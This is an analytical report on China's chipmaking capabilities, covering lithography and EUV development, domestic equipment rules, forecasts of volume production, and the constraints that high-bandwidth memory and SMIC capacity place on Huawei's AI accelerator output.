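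A chip factory needs software to calculate what to draw on the mask. Near the resolution limit, a scanner rounds off corners and shortens the ends of lines, so the mask needs distorted shapes that produce the intended ones on the wafer. Engineers calibrate the software by printing thousands of test patterns and measuring them. American companies lead this market too, but existing copies keep working when sales stop. The United States halted sales of design software to China in May 2025 and let them resume in July. Chinese companies, including Empyrean, offer alternatives, but if a factory switches, it must recalibrate its models and chip designers must check their designs again.

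### Etching and deposition

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) needs only one exposure to draw its lines, but it also needs two spacer depositions and at least five etches, not counting the steps that cut the lines. China can therefore compensate for some of its weakness in lithography with etching and deposition tools, which it is better at making. Naura, which makes both, became the world's fifth-largest chip equipment company by sales in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Naura and its smaller rival AMEC split nearly all of China's domestic sales of dry etchers.

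Chinese suppliers are weakest in atomic layer deposition (ALD), the type of deposition that spacers need most. ALD builds up a film one layer of atoms at a time. Factories usually use it to control spacer thickness, because a 10 nm spacer that comes out 1 nm too thick makes the finished line 10% too wide. CSET's *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive* (2025) found that Chinese companies had less than 1% of the world market for ALD tools in 2024, compared with 7% for all deposition tools. Piotech and AMEC now sell ALD tools, so the share may have risen.

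China is further along in etching, but still depends on foreign equipment. In December 2025, two sources told Reuters that Naura had successfully deployed its etchers at 14 nm and was in the early stages of testing them on SMIC's 7 nm line (Reuters, *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers*, 2025). Naura also makes replacements for the worn parts that hold wafers in place inside Lam Research's machines, which Lam can no longer service.

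Lam's revenue in China rose 36% in 2025, while Tokyo Electron's fell 20% and Applied Materials' fell 12%. Lin and colleagues attribute Lam's growth to demand from makers of advanced logic chips, and note that most dry etchers are not banned. The buyers presumably included factories that American rules didn't classify as advanced. Their purchases suggest that Chinese chipmakers still prefer American etchers for difficult work when they can get them.

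The deposition tools need pure chemicals, many of them Japanese. One is dichlorosilane, a gas used to make silicon films. Japan is the leading producer of its purest grade, according to Chan and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*. Yet in September 2026, as part of an anti-dumping case, China began requiring deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of the gas from Japan. China probably would not make the gas so much more expensive for its own chipmakers if it expected them to run short.

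### Process engineers

Process engineers choose the settings for every machine and work out why chips fail. If a line on the chip comes out too narrow, the cause could be the scanner, the resist, the bake or the etch, and adjusting the wrong one makes things worse. The AI Futures Project suggests that Chinese chipmakers may be less able than TSMC to tell whether a fault comes from a new scanner or from another step, which would also slow the scanner's development.

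SMIC acquired much of this skill by hiring. Its co-chief executive, Liang Mong Song, came from TSMC and Samsung and brought engineers with him. In a 2021 CSET survey of only seven experts, skilled people were rated China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment, about as important as investment, blueprints and access to foreign machines combined. The survey question concerned building the machines, not running them. SMIC's progress from N+1 to N+3 shows that its own engineers can now develop new processes. Hua Hong is reportedly licensing two of these processes, which will test how well SMIC's knowledge transfers to another company.

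### What only EUV would require

A 7 nm line with immersion scanners needs no EUV materials, but a factory with EUV scanners would need at least four more products that China can't yet make commercially.

**EUV resist** receives far fewer photons than 193 nm resist does at the same dose, because each EUV photon carries 14 times as much energy. At a typical dose of 30 millijoules per square centimeter, about 2,000 EUV photons land on a square 10 nm wide, and the number varies randomly by about 2%. The same dose of 193 nm light delivers about 29,000 photons and varies by 0.6%. The resist absorbs only some of the EUV photons, which makes the variation worse. TrendForce reports that only JSR, TOK and Shin-Etsu can mass-produce EUV resist. The AI Futures Project says China has barely begun research on it, though 中国电子报 reports that a project at the resist maker Beijing Kehua passed a state review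 in 2018. Without an EUV scanner, Chinese chemists have had few chances to test such resists.

Tokyo Electron makes the coater-developers that commercial EUV lines use. Japan has required export licenses for them since 2023.

**EUV mask blanks** come from Hoya and AGC. A bump only a few nanometers high beneath a blank's mirror layers can distort the reflected light and print a defect. Inspection at longer wavelengths may miss the bump, so mask makers use EUV inspection machines from the Japanese company Lasertec. Japan also controls these machines.

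The Shenzhen prototype could print its first test chips with small amounts of experimental resist and imperfect masks. Volume production would need all of these products to be of consistent quality. China could therefore finish a working EUV scanner and still wait years to use it for large AI dies. But EUV would ease other bottlenecks, because a single EUV exposure avoids many of the deposition and etch steps that multi-patterning requires.

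### The 50% rule

Chinese authorities reportedly require at least half of the equipment in new chip factories to be domestic. Three people told Reuters in December 2025 that chipmakers seeking approval to build or expand must prove this with their procurement tenders, and that officials usually reject applications that fall short. The government hasn't published the rule. It is looser for advanced production lines, where Chinese equipment isn't fully available, so it puts the least pressure on the factories that make AI chips.

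It is also unclear whether "half" refers to the number of machines or their cost. If Chinese machines cost a little over half as much as foreign ones, a factory that bought equal numbers of each would spend only about 36% of its equipment budget on Chinese machines. That is close to Yole Group's forecast of 39% for the whole country in 2030. Under either definition, a factory could meet the requirement with Chinese etching, deposition and cleaning tools and still buy every scanner from ASML.

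The clearest sign that the rule is achievable comes from the memory maker YMTC, which plans to buy as much as 70% of the equipment for its fourth factory from Chinese suppliers, a much higher share than in its existing ones (Wang, 2026, *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab*). Flash memory is a favorable case because its makers increase a chip's capacity mainly by stacking more layers, which takes more etching and deposition but not finer lithography. YMTC still needs foreign tools for its advanced products (Li, 2026, *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*).

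The rule's wider effect is hard to isolate. Chinese toolmakers were already gaining customers because of American export controls, and imports still reached a record in 2025, according to the American think tank Silverado (2026). Most of those purchases came before the rule could have had much influence. Toolmakers now have record orders extending into 2027, but late component deliveries could delay them (Li, *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*, 2026). Nine of the ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased their revenue by 13.9% to 49.1% in the first half of 2026, though their profit margins mostly didn't improve (Hsiao, *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, 2026).

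The rule has so far led to many lithography orders but few machines. State-linked buyers placed 421 orders for domestic lithography equipment and parts in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan. The average order was about 2 million yuan, or less than $300,000, which suggests that most were for parts. SMEE's krypton fluoride scanner cost about 110 million yuan, so the total would have bought fewer than eight.

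Industry leaders want the government to go further. In March 2026, SMIC's co-founder and the heads of YMTC, Naura and Empyrean called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for consolidation. In an article quoted by the AI Futures Project, Chinese academics and executives propose stable production at 14 nm and a trial 7 nm line with only Chinese equipment under the five-year plan that runs to 2030. A trial line would show which tools can work together, but it could still use Japanese resist.

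## When could Chinese machines reach volume production?

Chinese immersion machines will probably start making 7 nm chips in volume between 2030 and 2035. Chinese EUV machines will probably start making 5 nm chips in volume in the late 2030s or early 2040s. Published forecasts range from 2028 to 2044, partly because they cover different events.

### What counts as success

A new scanner passes several milestones on the way to volume production: a working light source, a printed pattern, a working chip, delivery to a factory, and, after long testing, the use of several machines to make chips for sale. ASML had an EUV prototype in 2001, began shipping demonstration machines in 2006, and shipped its first model for high-volume production in 2017. Samsung and TSMC put that model into commercial use for 7 nm chips in 2019, and 5 nm production followed in 2020. Because commercial use began about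 18 years after the prototype, the accuracy of a prediction in 2000 that ASML would soon have EUV depends on which milestone was meant.

China's immersion machines are somewhere between delivery and volume production. Its EUV prototype has produced light, and nobody has reported a printed pattern.

"Volume production" is ambiguous. It can mean building many machines or making many chips with them. Aishengna could build 100 scanners a year for 28 nm chips without any of them ever making a 7 nm chip. Forecasting questions are often ambiguous too. The AI Futures Project criticizes a Metaculus question about when China will make EUV equipment domestically. The answer depends on the phrase "fully functional EUV lithography machine", which a single prototype might satisfy many years before any commercial machine does.

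### Counting forward from ASML's history

In June 2026, the AI Futures Project and The Substrate published the most explicit forecast of when domestic immersion machines will enter large-scale commercial use at 7 nm, and when domestic EUV machines will do so at 5 nm or below. They used ASML's development times as a guide for both predictions.

One of its methods looks for the ASML machine that most resembles China's best and adds the time ASML needed from there. For immersion DUV, the calculation goes like this:

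1. China's best machine in 2025 was Yuliangsheng's 28 nm prototype, which SMIC was testing. The project judges it similar to ASML's systems of 2007.
2. ASML took eight years from 2007 to ship the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips. TSMC began commercial 7 nm production three years later, in 2018.
3. Adding 8 years to 2025 gives 2033, and adding 11 gives 2036.

The other method covers whole industries. It measures how long the world's chip industry took to bring a technology to commercial maturity, then adds that time to the year China started working on it.

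| Milestone | Interval abroad | Chinese starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm immersion, by machine | 2007 to 2015 or 2018 | Prototype of 2025 | 2033–2036 |
| 7 nm immersion, by industry | 1988 to 2018 (30 years) | SMEE's founding in 2002 | 2032 |
| 7 nm immersion, by industry | 1991 to 2018 (27 years) | SMEE's first krypton fluoride scanner in 2011 | 2038 |
| 5 nm EUV, by machine | 2006 or 2008 to 2020 | Prototype of 2025 | 2037–2039 |
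| 5 nm EUV, by industry | 1997 to 2020 (23 years) | 2015 or 2021 | 2038–2044 |

Nikon delivered the first DUV machine for research in 1988, and ASML shipped its first krypton fluoride scanner in 1991. An industry consortium began commercial EUV development in 1997. The project dates the start of China's EUV effort to either 2015, when China published its Made in China 2025 industrial plan, or 2021, when Huawei took a central role.

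The project treats the midpoint of each range as its median, which puts 7 nm immersion production at about 2035 and EUV at 2038 or 2041. It presents these dates as base rates, starting points that should be adjusted for other evidence, but gives no adjusted dates. It concludes that anyone who predicts either milestone in the 2020s needs strong reasons.

### How far to trust the method

The industry method can be tested on immersion scanners, which China has already built. ASML shipped its first immersion scanner in 2004, 13 years after its first krypton fluoride machine. Adding 13 years to SMEE's krypton fluoride scanner of 2011 predicts a Chinese immersion scanner in 2024. SMIC was testing one in 2025, a year later than predicted. Counting from Nikon's 1988 machine instead gives an interval of 16 years. Adding that to SMEE's founding in 2002 predicts 2018, seven years too early.

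The larger error probably arises because the second calculation compares a delivered machine with a newly founded company. The 2032 forecast for 7 nm makes the same mismatched comparison, so it deserves less weight than the 2038 forecast, which compares two krypton fluoride scanners. The project acknowledges that SMEE started with much less than ASML, which grew out of earlier work at Philips. But Yuliangsheng had an immersion machine in testing about three years after its founding, so Chinese development may have sped up since SMEE's early years.

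The EUV dates depend just as much on judgment. Moving China's start from 2015 to 2021 makes the estimate six years later. Matching the Shenzhen prototype to ASML's demonstration machines may also be generous, since ASML shipped those to outside users and the Chinese machine is still in its builders' laboratory. Matching it to ASML's 2001 prototype would give 2044 instead of 2037–2039.

ASML is also the only company that has brought an EUV machine to market. Nikon and Canon both worked on EUV but never sold a machine. A forecast based only on ASML's history leaves out the possibility that a project stalls, so volume production could come later than the forecast's latest date.

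For immersion DUV, though, there is good reason to expect an earlier date. In 2007 no chipmaker was ready to make 7 nm chips, so ASML had no customers for a machine that could. The rest of the industry needed part of the 11 years to 2018 to develop transistors, etching and materials. SMIC already has a 7 nm process that works with ASML's scanners, so a Chinese toolmaker only has to build the scanner, which SMIC can try on a single layer at a time. This argument is weaker for EUV, because no Chinese factory has a process that uses it.

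### Did the news of July 2026 refute the forecast?

A month after the forecast came out, The Information and Reuters reported that Aishengna had begun producing immersion machines. The reported machine is a 28 nm model, so it did not meet the 7 nm milestone. Tom's Hardware says the first units are for testing on production lines, not for volume output. All About Industries reports expectations that multi-patterning will allow the machine to make 7 nm and perhaps 5 nm chips, but gives no overlay figures to support them.

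The news was slightly ahead of the AI Futures Project's forecast of a production machine similar to ASML's NXT:1950i in 2027. If Aishengna's 2026 machine is already comparable to the NXT:1950i, the calculation can start from 2026. ASML shipped the NXT:1950i in 2009, six years before the NXT:1980Di and nine years before TSMC's 7 nm production. Adding those intervals to 2026 gives 2032 to 2035, one year earlier than before. All About Industries dates the NXT:1950i to 2008, which would make both intervals a year longer and leave the forecast unchanged.

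In June the project wrote that Chinese chipmakers had shown little appetite for inferior domestic scanners, and it named their willingness to adopt them as one of the most valuable signals to watch. A month later, three of the largest chipmakers were reportedly waiting for deliveries. *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* quotes Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Center, as saying that for Chinese customers "it may be this or nothing." If SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT use the machines to process real wafers, Aishengna will get the test results that SMEE lacked for two decades. This prospect makes the later dates, such as 2038, less likely, but it is not evidence for a date in the 2020s, because ASML also had willing customers and still needed years to improve its machines.

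### What others predict

Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS expect China to reach high-volume production of immersion DUV machines within two to five years and think it unlikely to develop EUV machines within the next decade, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Counting from September 2026, immersion machines would reach high-volume production between 2028 and 2031, and EUV machines would be unlikely before 2036. The immersion forecast looks several years more optimistic than the AI Futures Project's, but it concerns the production of machines and doesn't mention 7 nm chips. Both forecasts could be right if Aishengna is building dozens of 28 nm scanners a year by 2030.

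The UBS team, led by Francois-Xavier Bouvignies, based its view on Chinese patents for light sources and laser subsystems. It judged them about as mature as ASML's technology was in 2004, roughly 15 years before ASML's EUV machines went into mass production. At the same pace, China would reach mass production in about 2041. Patents are weak evidence for this because they show what engineers have designed, not whether it runs reliably. The comparison also leaves out the mirrors, where the Shenzhen prototype reportedly lags most. TNW's headline, *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*, understates the forecast because "this decade" ends in 2030 and UBS's period runs to 2036.

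Dylan Patel, who heads SemiAnalysis, is more optimistic. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in a March 2026 interview whether China would have fully domestic DUV by 2030, he answered, "I think for sure." He also expected China to have working EUV machines by then, but didn't think it would be able to manufacture many yet. He thought China might build on the order of 100 DUV machines a year in 2030, but called this number a shot in the dark. To reach it from the 20 planned for 2027, output would have to grow by about 70% a year.

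Patel's EUV forecast is closer to the others than it first appears. He said ASML needed another five to seven years to get from a working laboratory machine to mass production in a factory. If China has working machines in 2030 and takes as long as ASML did, volume production would begin between 2035 and 2037. His DUV answer did not specify immersion or 7 nm. He also said that some Chinese toolmakers still buy parts from Japan, and that a fully domestic machine would need Chinese lenses and stages. In November 2026, the pseudonymous lithography engineer @lithos_graphein wrote that estimates of 2030 for the immersion machines now under export bans are "wrong".

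### Ten to fifteen years behind

The most quoted estimate comes from ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet. He told the Dutch newspaper NRC in December 2024 that because of the EUV ban "China will lag 10 to 15 years behind the West", according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*. He was describing the gap between Chinese and Western chipmaking, but journalists often misread the estimate as a prediction of when China would have its own EUV machine. He said only that China would struggle to recreate the machine, as Fortune (2024) reported.

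Fouquet gave the same 10 to 15 years in a podcast in November 2026. Read literally, that lag means China would begin making 5 nm chips with EUV between 2030 and 2035, since TSMC began in 2020. 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026) put the number under a headline about how far China is from an EUV machine, which turns the lag into a forecast for 2036 to 2041.

An estimate from Zeiss, which makes ASML's mirrors, is ambiguous in the same way. In September 2026 Frank Rohmund, the head of its semiconductor division, called 15 years a "reasonable assumption" but conceded that Chinese progress is hard to judge. *China lags ASML by 15 years in key chipmaking technology* reports that China may need 15 years to create EUV equipment, which would mean about 2041. According to the German report *EUV-Lithografie-Technologie* (2026), he said that China is 15 years behind in developing such equipment. That would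 put China where ASML was in 2011, nine years before 5 nm production. At ASML's pace, China would reach that stage in 2035.

Few people know more about the difficulty of EUV than these two executives, but neither has inside knowledge of the Chinese project. Their companies also have commercial reasons to say Chinese EUV is far off. Investors worry about a Chinese competitor, and ASML argues that it can keep selling older machines to China without giving up its lead. In the same podcast, Fouquet said the DUV machines ASML now sells there use a platform from 2015, and that the company has developed eight generations since.

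### Crowds, experts and official plans

In late 2024 the American research organization RAND's Forecasting Initiative asked the public for forecasts about both types of machine. Its question *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) set a deadline of January 1, 2030 and required a throughput of at least 90 wafers an hour. Machines used only for research, prototypes or demonstrations wouldn't count. The final crowd forecast was a 45% chance.

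That looks much too high today. With mirrors as good as ASML's, a machine would need a light source of about 150 W to process 90 wafers an hour, ten times the output Langdao advertises. The Shenzhen prototype has not yet made a working chip and has about three years left to become a commercial machine. The forecasters didn't know about the prototype, which Reuters revealed a year later. They also had little reason to research the question carefully, because RAND didn't score their answers.

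RAND's other question was whether a Chinese organization would produce immersion machines capable of 140 wafers an hour before January 1, 2026. No public evidence shows that one did. RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* later compared the crowd's forecasts with those from an expert workshop. The experts used the Delphi method, revising their estimates over several rounds after seeing the group's answers. They were slightly more accurate than the crowd, according to ThinkTankWeekly's summary (2026). Only the 2026 deadline had passed when the study came out, so the result doesn't show who is better at forecasting EUV.

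China has a mixed record of meeting its own lithography targets. The technical roadmap for Made in China 2025 called for domestic production of immersion machines before 2025 and of EUV machines before 2030, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. Production of immersion machines reportedly began in 2026, so China missed a ten-year target by less than two years. The roadmap also called for Chinese companies to supply half of the country's 90 nm lithography machines before 2020. China fell much further short of that easier target, because SMEE's 90 nm scanner found almost no buyers.

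Chinese academics and executives have proposed a trial 7 nm line with only domestic equipment for the five-year plan that runs to 2030. According to a news report copied on SemiWiki, they treat EUV as a matter of combining existing breakthroughs in lasers, stages and optics, and call this integration "a problem that must be solved" by 2030. These are proposals to the government, not official targets. A trial line in 2030 would be consistent with large-scale 7 nm production in the early 2030s, and the AI Futures Project reads the proposal the same way. The proposal is more cautious than Patel's forecast, even though the people behind it, including the chairman of Naura, would gain from promising more.

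### What could shorten the time

Chinese engineers can skip some of ASML's detours, such as trying xenon as the fuel for its EUV light source before switching to tin. They can also draw on decades of published research and, as in Shenzhen, on former ASML employees.

Espionage could also help China. The AI Futures Project writes that China has hacked ASML and related institutions several times, and that a former employee took trade secrets to China. ASML considered that theft unlikely to be material to its business, but said in its 2023 annual report that attacks were becoming more frequent. Stolen drawings and software would help more with designing parts than with making them.

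Money is unlikely to be the limiting factor. ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years, according to RAND's question page. The third phase of the Big Fund, China's state investment fund for chips, has $48 billion and lists lithography as a target. The fund also has to support the rest of the chip industry, but it could cover ASML's EUV research spending several times over. It can also support suppliers that have no business case, whereas ASML had to persuade its suppliers that EUV would eventually be profitable.

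The effect of AI is harder to estimate. An EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code, and coding agents can already write and test software of that kind. Better simulations could replace some experiments, and AI could find patterns in machine data that engineers miss. But polishing lenses and processing wafers would still take time. Suppose half of the 11 years in the immersion forecast went into design, software and analysis, and the other half into waiting for parts and wafers. If AI made the first half five times faster and left the second unchanged, development would take 6.6 years, and the forecast of 2036 would become 2031 or 2032. Even if the first half took no time at all, development would still take 5.5 years, unless AI also reduced the number of experiments.

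There is little public evidence that AI speeds up the development of physical machines like these. ASML expects AI's effect on chipmaking to unfold over 10 to 15 years, according to TechSpot's *ASML says AI's effect on chipmaking will unfold* (2026). It may happen faster, given how quickly AI has taken over programming. But ASML will also benefit. In 2025 it formed a partnership with the French company Mistral AI, partly to bring better machines to customers sooner, as Fouquet explained in ASML's *In conversation with our CEO, Christophe Fouquet*. AI could therefore help China build a machine sooner without narrowing the gap to ASML's.

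### What could lengthen it

Zeiss and Trumpf, ASML's main EUV suppliers, were already world leaders in optics and lasers when they joined the project. Many Chinese suppliers grew out of universities and state institutes and have little experience of commercial production. One weak supplier can hold up the whole machine. If each of six critical parts has an 80% chance of being ready by a given year, and the chances are independent, the chance that all six will be ready is only 26%.

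ASML also had unusually helpful customers. TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in the company to sustain EUV development through more than a decade without commercial production, and a TSMC director described his engineers and ASML's as "one team". Chinese chipmakers have less experience at the most advanced nodes, and their yields there are already low. When many chips fail for other reasons, engineers need more wafers to detect the extra failures a new scanner causes. The factories most able to test a 7 nm scanner also make Huawei's AI chips, so every test wafer takes the place of one they could sell.

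Adding machines or people can't shorten some delays, because fixing one fault may reveal another that it had hidden. At nearly five months per 7 nm production run, ten such faults in a row would take about four years to fix. ASML went through the same process. Sterling notes that the company built its position in DUV through two decades of steady improvement in yield and throughput.

These times allow a rough estimate for immersion DUV that doesn't depend on ASML's history. If tests at 28 nm take two to three years from late 2026, as some Korean experts guess, they will end in 2028 or 2029. If Aishengna has developed a model with tighter overlay by then, and a factory needs six production runs to qualify it at 7 nm, those runs will add almost two and a half years. Volume production could then begin in 2031 or 2032. A problem with the lens or the laser could easily delay it by several years.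 It could start a little earlier if a ban on ASML's sales forced SMIC to accept scanners with poor yields.

Being a follower helps China more in EUV than in DUV because ASML explored so many dead ends, but more work also remains. The mirrors, resist, masks and factory process all have to mature, mostly one after another. The late 2030s therefore seem a reasonable central estimate for volume production, and 2030 is plausible only for a few working test chips.

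### The forecasts side by side

| Forecaster | Made in | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| State roadmap | 2015 | Domestic production before 2025 | Domestic production before 2030 |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, crowd | November 2024 | Result not published with the question | 45% chance of a 90-wafer-an-hour machine before 2030 |
| Fouquet, ASML | December 2024, November 2026 | None | No date; Chinese chipmaking is 10–15 years behind |
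| Chinese academics and executives | Early 2026 | Trial 7 nm line by 2030 | Integration of the main parts by 2030 |
| Dylan Patel | March 2026 | Fully domestic by 2030 | Working machines by 2030, but few of them |
| AI Futures Project | June 2026 | 7 nm chips at scale, 2032–2038 | 5 nm chips at scale, 2037–2044 |
| UBS | September 2026 | Machines in volume, 2028–2031 | Not before 2036 |
| Rohmund, Zeiss | September 2026 | None | About 15 years, or 15 years behind |

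Several observations would justify an earlier date for 7 nm immersion production, such as a measured overlay of 2.5 nm or better between two Chinese machines, or a phone or AI chip whose critical layers were demonstrably printed on a Chinese scanner. Production in the mid to late 2030s becomes more likely if Aishengna delivers far fewer than 20 machines in 2027, or if its customers are still testing them at 28 nm in 2030.

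For EUV, the most informative news would be a light source that delivers more than 100 W to the scanner for months, or a second machine installed in a chip factory. A single working chip in 2028 would show that the project is on schedule, but ASML's history suggests that volume production would still be about a decade away. If the prototype has made no chip by the end of 2030, even the early 2040s would start to look optimistic for volume production.

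Outsiders may learn of such events late. China's semiconductor industry association advised its members in 2024 to be careful when talking to foreigners, according to the journal American Affairs. The commerce ministry has since put TechInsights, whose teardowns identified SMIC's newest processes, on its unreliable entity list.

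## What limits China's output of AI chips today?

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits China's output of AI chips in 2026, and probably will again in 2027. SMIC can make enough logic dies for at least 800,000 Huawei accelerators a year, and perhaps for several million, but Chinese memory makers can supply HBM for fewer than 300,000. Huawei will still make roughly 1.5 million Ascend accelerators this year by also using old stocks of HBM, smuggled HBM and a slower type of memory. Together, those chips will have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's 2026 output.

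### From wafers to accelerators

A simple formula gives the number of accelerators that a factory's logic dies can support:

accelerators per year = wafers per month × 12 × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per accelerator

Actual output can be lower, because each accelerator also needs memory and some fail during packaging.

The most detailed capacity estimates come from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Its *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls these numbers conservative. The firm's *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* gives nearly 50,000 for 2025. Because both estimates come from the same firm, their agreement adds little support for either.

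Ascend chips get only part of this capacity. SMIC also makes Huawei's phone chips, and *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes many AI chip designers competing for the rest. In their baseline scenario, Patel and colleagues allocate at most 20,000 wafers a month to Ascend.

The table applies the formula to the Ascend 950, which has two logic dies of about 400 mm². The low case assumes that Huawei gets 5,000 wafers a month, about a tenth of SMIC's advanced capacity, and that 25% of the dies work. The high case assumes 20,000 wafers a month and a 50% yield. Both cases use Epoch AI's assumption that 20% of packages fail.

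| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per year | 60,000 | 240,000 |
| Dies, at 140 per wafer | 8.4 million | 33.6 million |
| Working dies | 2.1 million | 16.8 million |
| Pairs of working dies | 1.05 million | 8.4 million |
| Accelerators after packaging | 0.84 million | 6.7 million |
| Accelerators that 2026 HBM supply allows | 0.19 million | 0.36 million |

In both cases, the figure in the last row, which a later calculation explains, is much lower than the figure above it. Even if SMIC's yields and Huawei's share of SMIC's wafers are at the bottom of the plausible range, Huawei has too little HBM for all its logic dies.

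These figures leave out factories linked to Huawei. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They cite reports that the combined output of these factories could exceed SMIC's in 2026. That doesn't seem to have happened at advanced nodes. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, August 2026) still described SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class foundry.

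### The dies that TSMC made

TSMC, not SMIC, probably made most of the logic dies in Huawei's earlier accelerators. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made about 2.9 million Ascend dies that reached Huawei in violation of US export controls. Analysts believe Huawei obtained them through an intermediary, Sophgo, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei paid about $500 million for the dies. The analyst Lennart Heim also puts the total at around 3 million dies, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*.

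The Ascend 910B uses one of these dies and the 910C uses two. SemiAnalysis calculated that the stock was enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, which together use 2.9 million dies.

Patel and colleagues count 507,000 accelerators that Huawei shipped in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and expected it to ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Together, these accelerators contain 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. If a fifth of the packages failed, Huawei needed 2.5 to 2.8 million dies. TSMC's dies could therefore have supplied every Ascend accelerator of those two years.

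SMIC was also making Ascend dies by then, so TSMC's actual share was lower, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much. The American Enterprise Institute says most of the 2025 accelerators used TSMC's dies. The Council on Foreign Relations says in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that SMIC may have made few or none of the dies in the 910B and 910C. TechInsights found TSMC dies in a 910C it took apart, but one teardown can't show what share of all 910Cs contain them.

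Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by about June 2026, and in Epoch AI's model, Huawei also uses up the rest this year. From 2027, Huawei will probably depend on Chinese factories for all its Ascend dies. It may still get other chips from TSMC. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei has used shell companies to have TSMC make its data center processors and networking chips, which would free capacity at SMIC for Ascend.

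### Why HBM is hard to make

HBM is fast because thousands of short wires connect each stack to the logic die. To build a stack, the manufacturer etches holes through each DRAM die and fills them with copper to form vertical connections called through-silicon vias. The vias are several micrometers wide, more than a hundred times the width of the finest lines on a logic chip. The manufacturer then grinds the wafers down to a thickness of a few tens of micrometers, cuts them into dies, and bonds eight or twelve dies on top of one another. Thin dies crack and warp easily, and heat builds up in the middle of the stack.

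The DRAM dies still need immersion lithography, but not EUV. CXMT makes most of its memory on a process called G4, about two generations behind the leading one. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) write in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that its next process could also do without EUV, as Micron's equivalent did. Export controls cover only some of the equipment used to stack the dies. Epoch AI lists dicing machines and wafer bonders as uncontrolled. American companies can't sell China the machines that etch the vertical holes, but Tokyo Electron can.

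CXMT's main difficulty is yield. Wang and colleagues model two kinds of losses for its eight-layer HBM3, the generation that Nvidia's H100 uses. About 35% of the DRAM dies are good enough for HBM, and about 70% of the stacks survive assembly, so the overall yield is

0.35 × 0.70 = 0.25

Taller stacks have more chances to fail. If every layer has the same chance of success and 70% of eight-layer stacks survive, 59% of twelve-layer stacks would survive, and the overall yield would drop to 20%.

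Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* adds that yields could improve even more slowly if memory makers rely on new assembly tools from Chinese suppliers. For example, if an inspection tool misses a weak bond, the factory can go on adding good dies to a stack that will fail.

### The stockpile of foreign HBM

The United States announced export controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. Chinese companies had expected the rule for months. Samsung supplied them with 11.4 million HBM stacks, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline, according to Patel and colleagues. Other suppliers brought the total to about 13 million.

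A 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for 1.6 million of them. Epoch AI estimates how much was left for 2026:

1. Huawei received 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. It used four stacks in each of 300,000 910Bs and eight in each of 610,000 910Cs. That comes to 6.1 million stacks, or 7.6 million including failed packages.
3. The remaining 2.8 million stacks would supply another 280,000 910Cs after packaging losses.

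Epoch adds another 150,000 910Cs because Huawei probably also used smuggled HBM in 2025, which would leave more of the stockpile for 2026. Epoch calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. It starts with two Samsung distributors that analysts suspect of selling restricted memory to China, treats their unusually high revenue as proceeds from smuggling, and estimates the amount of memory sold by assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte.

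Patel and colleagues thought in September 2025 that this particular channel had closed after they exposed it. Wang and colleagues reported in June 2026 that some Chinese companies were still getting HBM3 through third countries. One method is to ship partly assembled modules, which the rules don't treat as finished AI chips, and then remove the HBM in China for use in domestic accelerators. The worldwide memory shortage may limit this trade, because suppliers can sell all the HBM they make to legal customers.

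### How much HBM China makes

CXMT postponed production of HBM3 to the second half of 2026, according to Mujtaba's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. It has since moved toward the faster HBM3E. In August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company was producing HBM3E in small quantities. In late October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that CXMT would start production even though as few as 20% of its chips were usable. Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026) puts the usable share at 20–30%, compared with about 70% at the Korean company SK Hynix, and says CXMT planned to start within two months.

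These yields are close to the 25% that Wang and colleagues modeled for the easier HBM3, which suggests that CXMT has made some progress. Forecasts for volume production differ. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* says mass production could come in 2027. In July, the Korean news report *중국 반도체 '새 장정' 7년…DUV 장비 자립 시동* (박, 2026) cited forecasts that CXMT would struggle to mass-produce HBM3 or HBM3E within two to three years. CXMT's yields explain the difference, because it could start mass production in 2027 and still need until 2029 to reach a yield that Korean manufacturers would accept.

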